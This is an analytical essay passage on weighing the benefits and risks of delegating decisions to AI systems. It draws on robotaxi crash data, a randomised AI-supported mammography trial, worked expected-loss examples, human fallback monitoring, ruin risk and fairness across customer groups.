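Some Waymo miles add to total driving instead of replacing human miles. Cheap or convenient robotaxis might lead people to travel more, and the cars drive empty between passengers. Waymo prevents about 3.1 injury crashes for every million human miles it replaces and adds about 0.67 for every million new miles. Injury crashes would rise overall only if more than about 82% of Waymo's miles were new. Waymo gives the threshold as a rise of more than 80% in overall travel, but it depends on the share of Waymo's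 own miles that are new. By either threshold, new travel seems unlikely to have cancelled the reduction in injuries.

### Evidence from medicine

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a randomised Swedish trial of breast screening in which about half of 105,915 women had AI-supported screening and the rest had the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). The AI-supported group also had fewer "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase,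 so the difference may be due to chance.

The improvement did not come with more false alarms, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Interim results had also shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, so the only decision delegated to the AI was whether a second radiologist would read the scan. The result is strong evidence for this arrangement but provides little evidence about what would happen without radiologists.

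A missed slow-growing cancer and a missed aggressive one lower the detection rate equally, although the aggressive one usually does more harm. AI-supported screening could therefore have detected more cancers overall and still had a higher expected loss, if it had missed mostly aggressive ones. The trial found no sign of this. According to epocrates, the AI-supported group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types.

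#### People and AI together

The best baseline for a person assisted by AI may be the same person working alone. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues this for laboratory safety, where other researchers had judged AI models unsafe because the models identified fewer than 70% of hazards. A person who notices 80% of hazards misses 20%. If an AI system independently notices 70%, the two together miss 6%.

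If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, the person could become much less careful, noticing only a third of hazards, and the pair would still match the person's original performance. But if the AI noticed only hazards that the person would have found anyway, it would add nothing, and any loss of attention would make the pair worse than the person alone. Radpour acknowledges that errors become most dangerous when people defer uncritically to the AI.

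### Why success may not carry over

People make decisions in driving and breast screening very often, they broadly agree on what counts as an error, and the outcome usually becomes clear within a few years. Many other decisions lack these features. A company that delegates its choice of suppliers, its hiring or its response to a lawsuit may make only a few such decisions a year. If a supplier fails, the company often can't tell whether another choice would have been better.

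*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes a similar distinction within medicine between perceptual tasks, such as flagging a finding in an image, and open-ended reasoning, in which a doctor combines unstructured information into a diagnosis and a treatment plan. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials.

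Results don't always transfer even within one task. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the new scans differed too much from the old ones.

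Better versions of an AI may also improve mainly on errors that people already catch. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the kind of AI used in the Swedish trial. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share stayed at about 45%. An accuracy figure based on the first group would have improved, although the AI had become no better at spotting cancers in the second.

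For open-ended decisions, the human error rate is often unknown as well. The rule of three applies to people too, so a company that makes only a few such decisions a year cannot measure how often people get them wrong. A lack of evidence is therefore not automatically a reason to prefer people. A company that cannot measure either error rate has to rely on judgement, and has more reason to choose the arrangement whose mistakes it can reverse.

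### Gains and who bears the losses

Delegation can be worthwhile even when it increases expected loss. If an agent saves $5 per refund and has an expected loss of $1, its net benefit is $4. If another agent gains $400 per large payment, perhaps through faster delivery and early-payment discounts, and has an expected loss of $100, its net benefit is $300. The second agent's expected loss is 100 times the first's, but its net benefit is 75 times as large.

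The party that gains from delegation may not bear all the losses. Suppose the company keeps the whole $400 gain but bears only $20 of the $100 expected loss, while its suppliers bear the other $80. On average, the company gains $380 per payment and the suppliers lose $80. The company could compensate the suppliers fully and still keep $300, but they are worse off unless it does.

The same division can make harmful delegation profitable. If the gain is only $60, the company still comes out $40 ahead, but the suppliers lose $80, leaving a combined net loss of $40. Srivastava's rules do not let a company record a transfer of risk as a reduction in harm, so it could not describe this arrangement as safer.

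Driverless cars can also benefit people who did not choose to share the road with them. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening detected more cancers overall, but some women may have had a cancer that a second radiologist would have noticed. Those women would have lost out even though others benefited.

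### Counting only failures

A company or regulator that counts failures but ignores the cost of avoiding them can make the opposite mistake and delegate too little. deVadoss proves that counting only failures always favours handing work back to a person who fails less often, however much that person costs.

He illustrates this with simulated sequences of 2,000 tasks. An AI system fails on 2% of the first 1,000 tasks and 20% of the rest. Monitoring detects the deterioration about 55 tasks after it begins, on average, and hands the remaining work to a fallback that fails 1% of the time. This reduces the average number of failures from 220 to 41.

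If each failure costs $1,000, continuing with the AI loses about $220,000. Handing the work to a person lowers the total to $182,000 if that costs $150 per task, but raises it to $229,000 if it costs $200. The break-even cost is $190 per task, which is the 19-point difference in failure rates multiplied by $1,000. To account for human error, the c/p rule therefore uses the difference between the AI's error rate and the person's as p.

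When the AI's failure rate rises to only 8%, the break-even cost is about $70. Failures still fall from 100 to 84, so a regulator who saw only the failure counts would conclude that monitoring had helped, whatever it cost. Leaving out human failures would be even more misleading, because the fallback would look better even if people failed more often than the AI.

The total treats the cost of the fallback and the cost of failures as interchangeable, but the company may pay for the fallback while its customers bear the failures. Customers may want a $200 fallback even if it raises the total, and a company could use the total to justify saving money at their expense.

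### Ruin and fairness

Even a complete account of expected gains and losses may not settle whether to delegate. A company with $10 million in reserves might choose between staff whose many small errors cost $1.2 million every year and an agent with a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million. The agent's expected loss is lower, at $1 million, but one such loss could bankrupt the company. Srivastava therefore requires a separate test for systems that could cause severe harm. The company must estimate its loss in a severe but plausible scenario, and a low expected loss cannot make up for skipping this estimate.

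A defender of expected loss can reply that the $1 million figure leaves out some of the harm. If bankruptcy would cost workers and creditors another $30 million, the agent's expected loss rises to $1.3 million, and keeping the staff is better. The company can also give extra weight to very large losses and still choose the option with the lowest weighted average. But someone has to choose the weights, and Srivastava holds that some prohibited harms are unacceptable whatever the benefit.

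An AI system can also make fewer errors overall but treat some customers less fairly. Suppose staff err on 1% of decisions about 100,000 customers, making 1,000 errors. An AI system errs on 0.4% of decisions about 95,000 of them but on 3% of decisions about the other 5,000, perhaps because their records are unusual. Total errors fall to 530, but errors affecting the smaller group triple from 50 to 150.

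Rejecting the AI would prevent 100 errors in the smaller group but cause 570 in the larger one, so refusing to delegate also harms people. If the company can identify the smaller group in advance, it can leave decisions about that group to its staff and reduce the total to 430 errors, fewer than with either the staff or the AI alone. If it can't, the AI has the lower expected loss, but someone who believes that no group should be made worse off would keep the staff. More accurate error rates would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.
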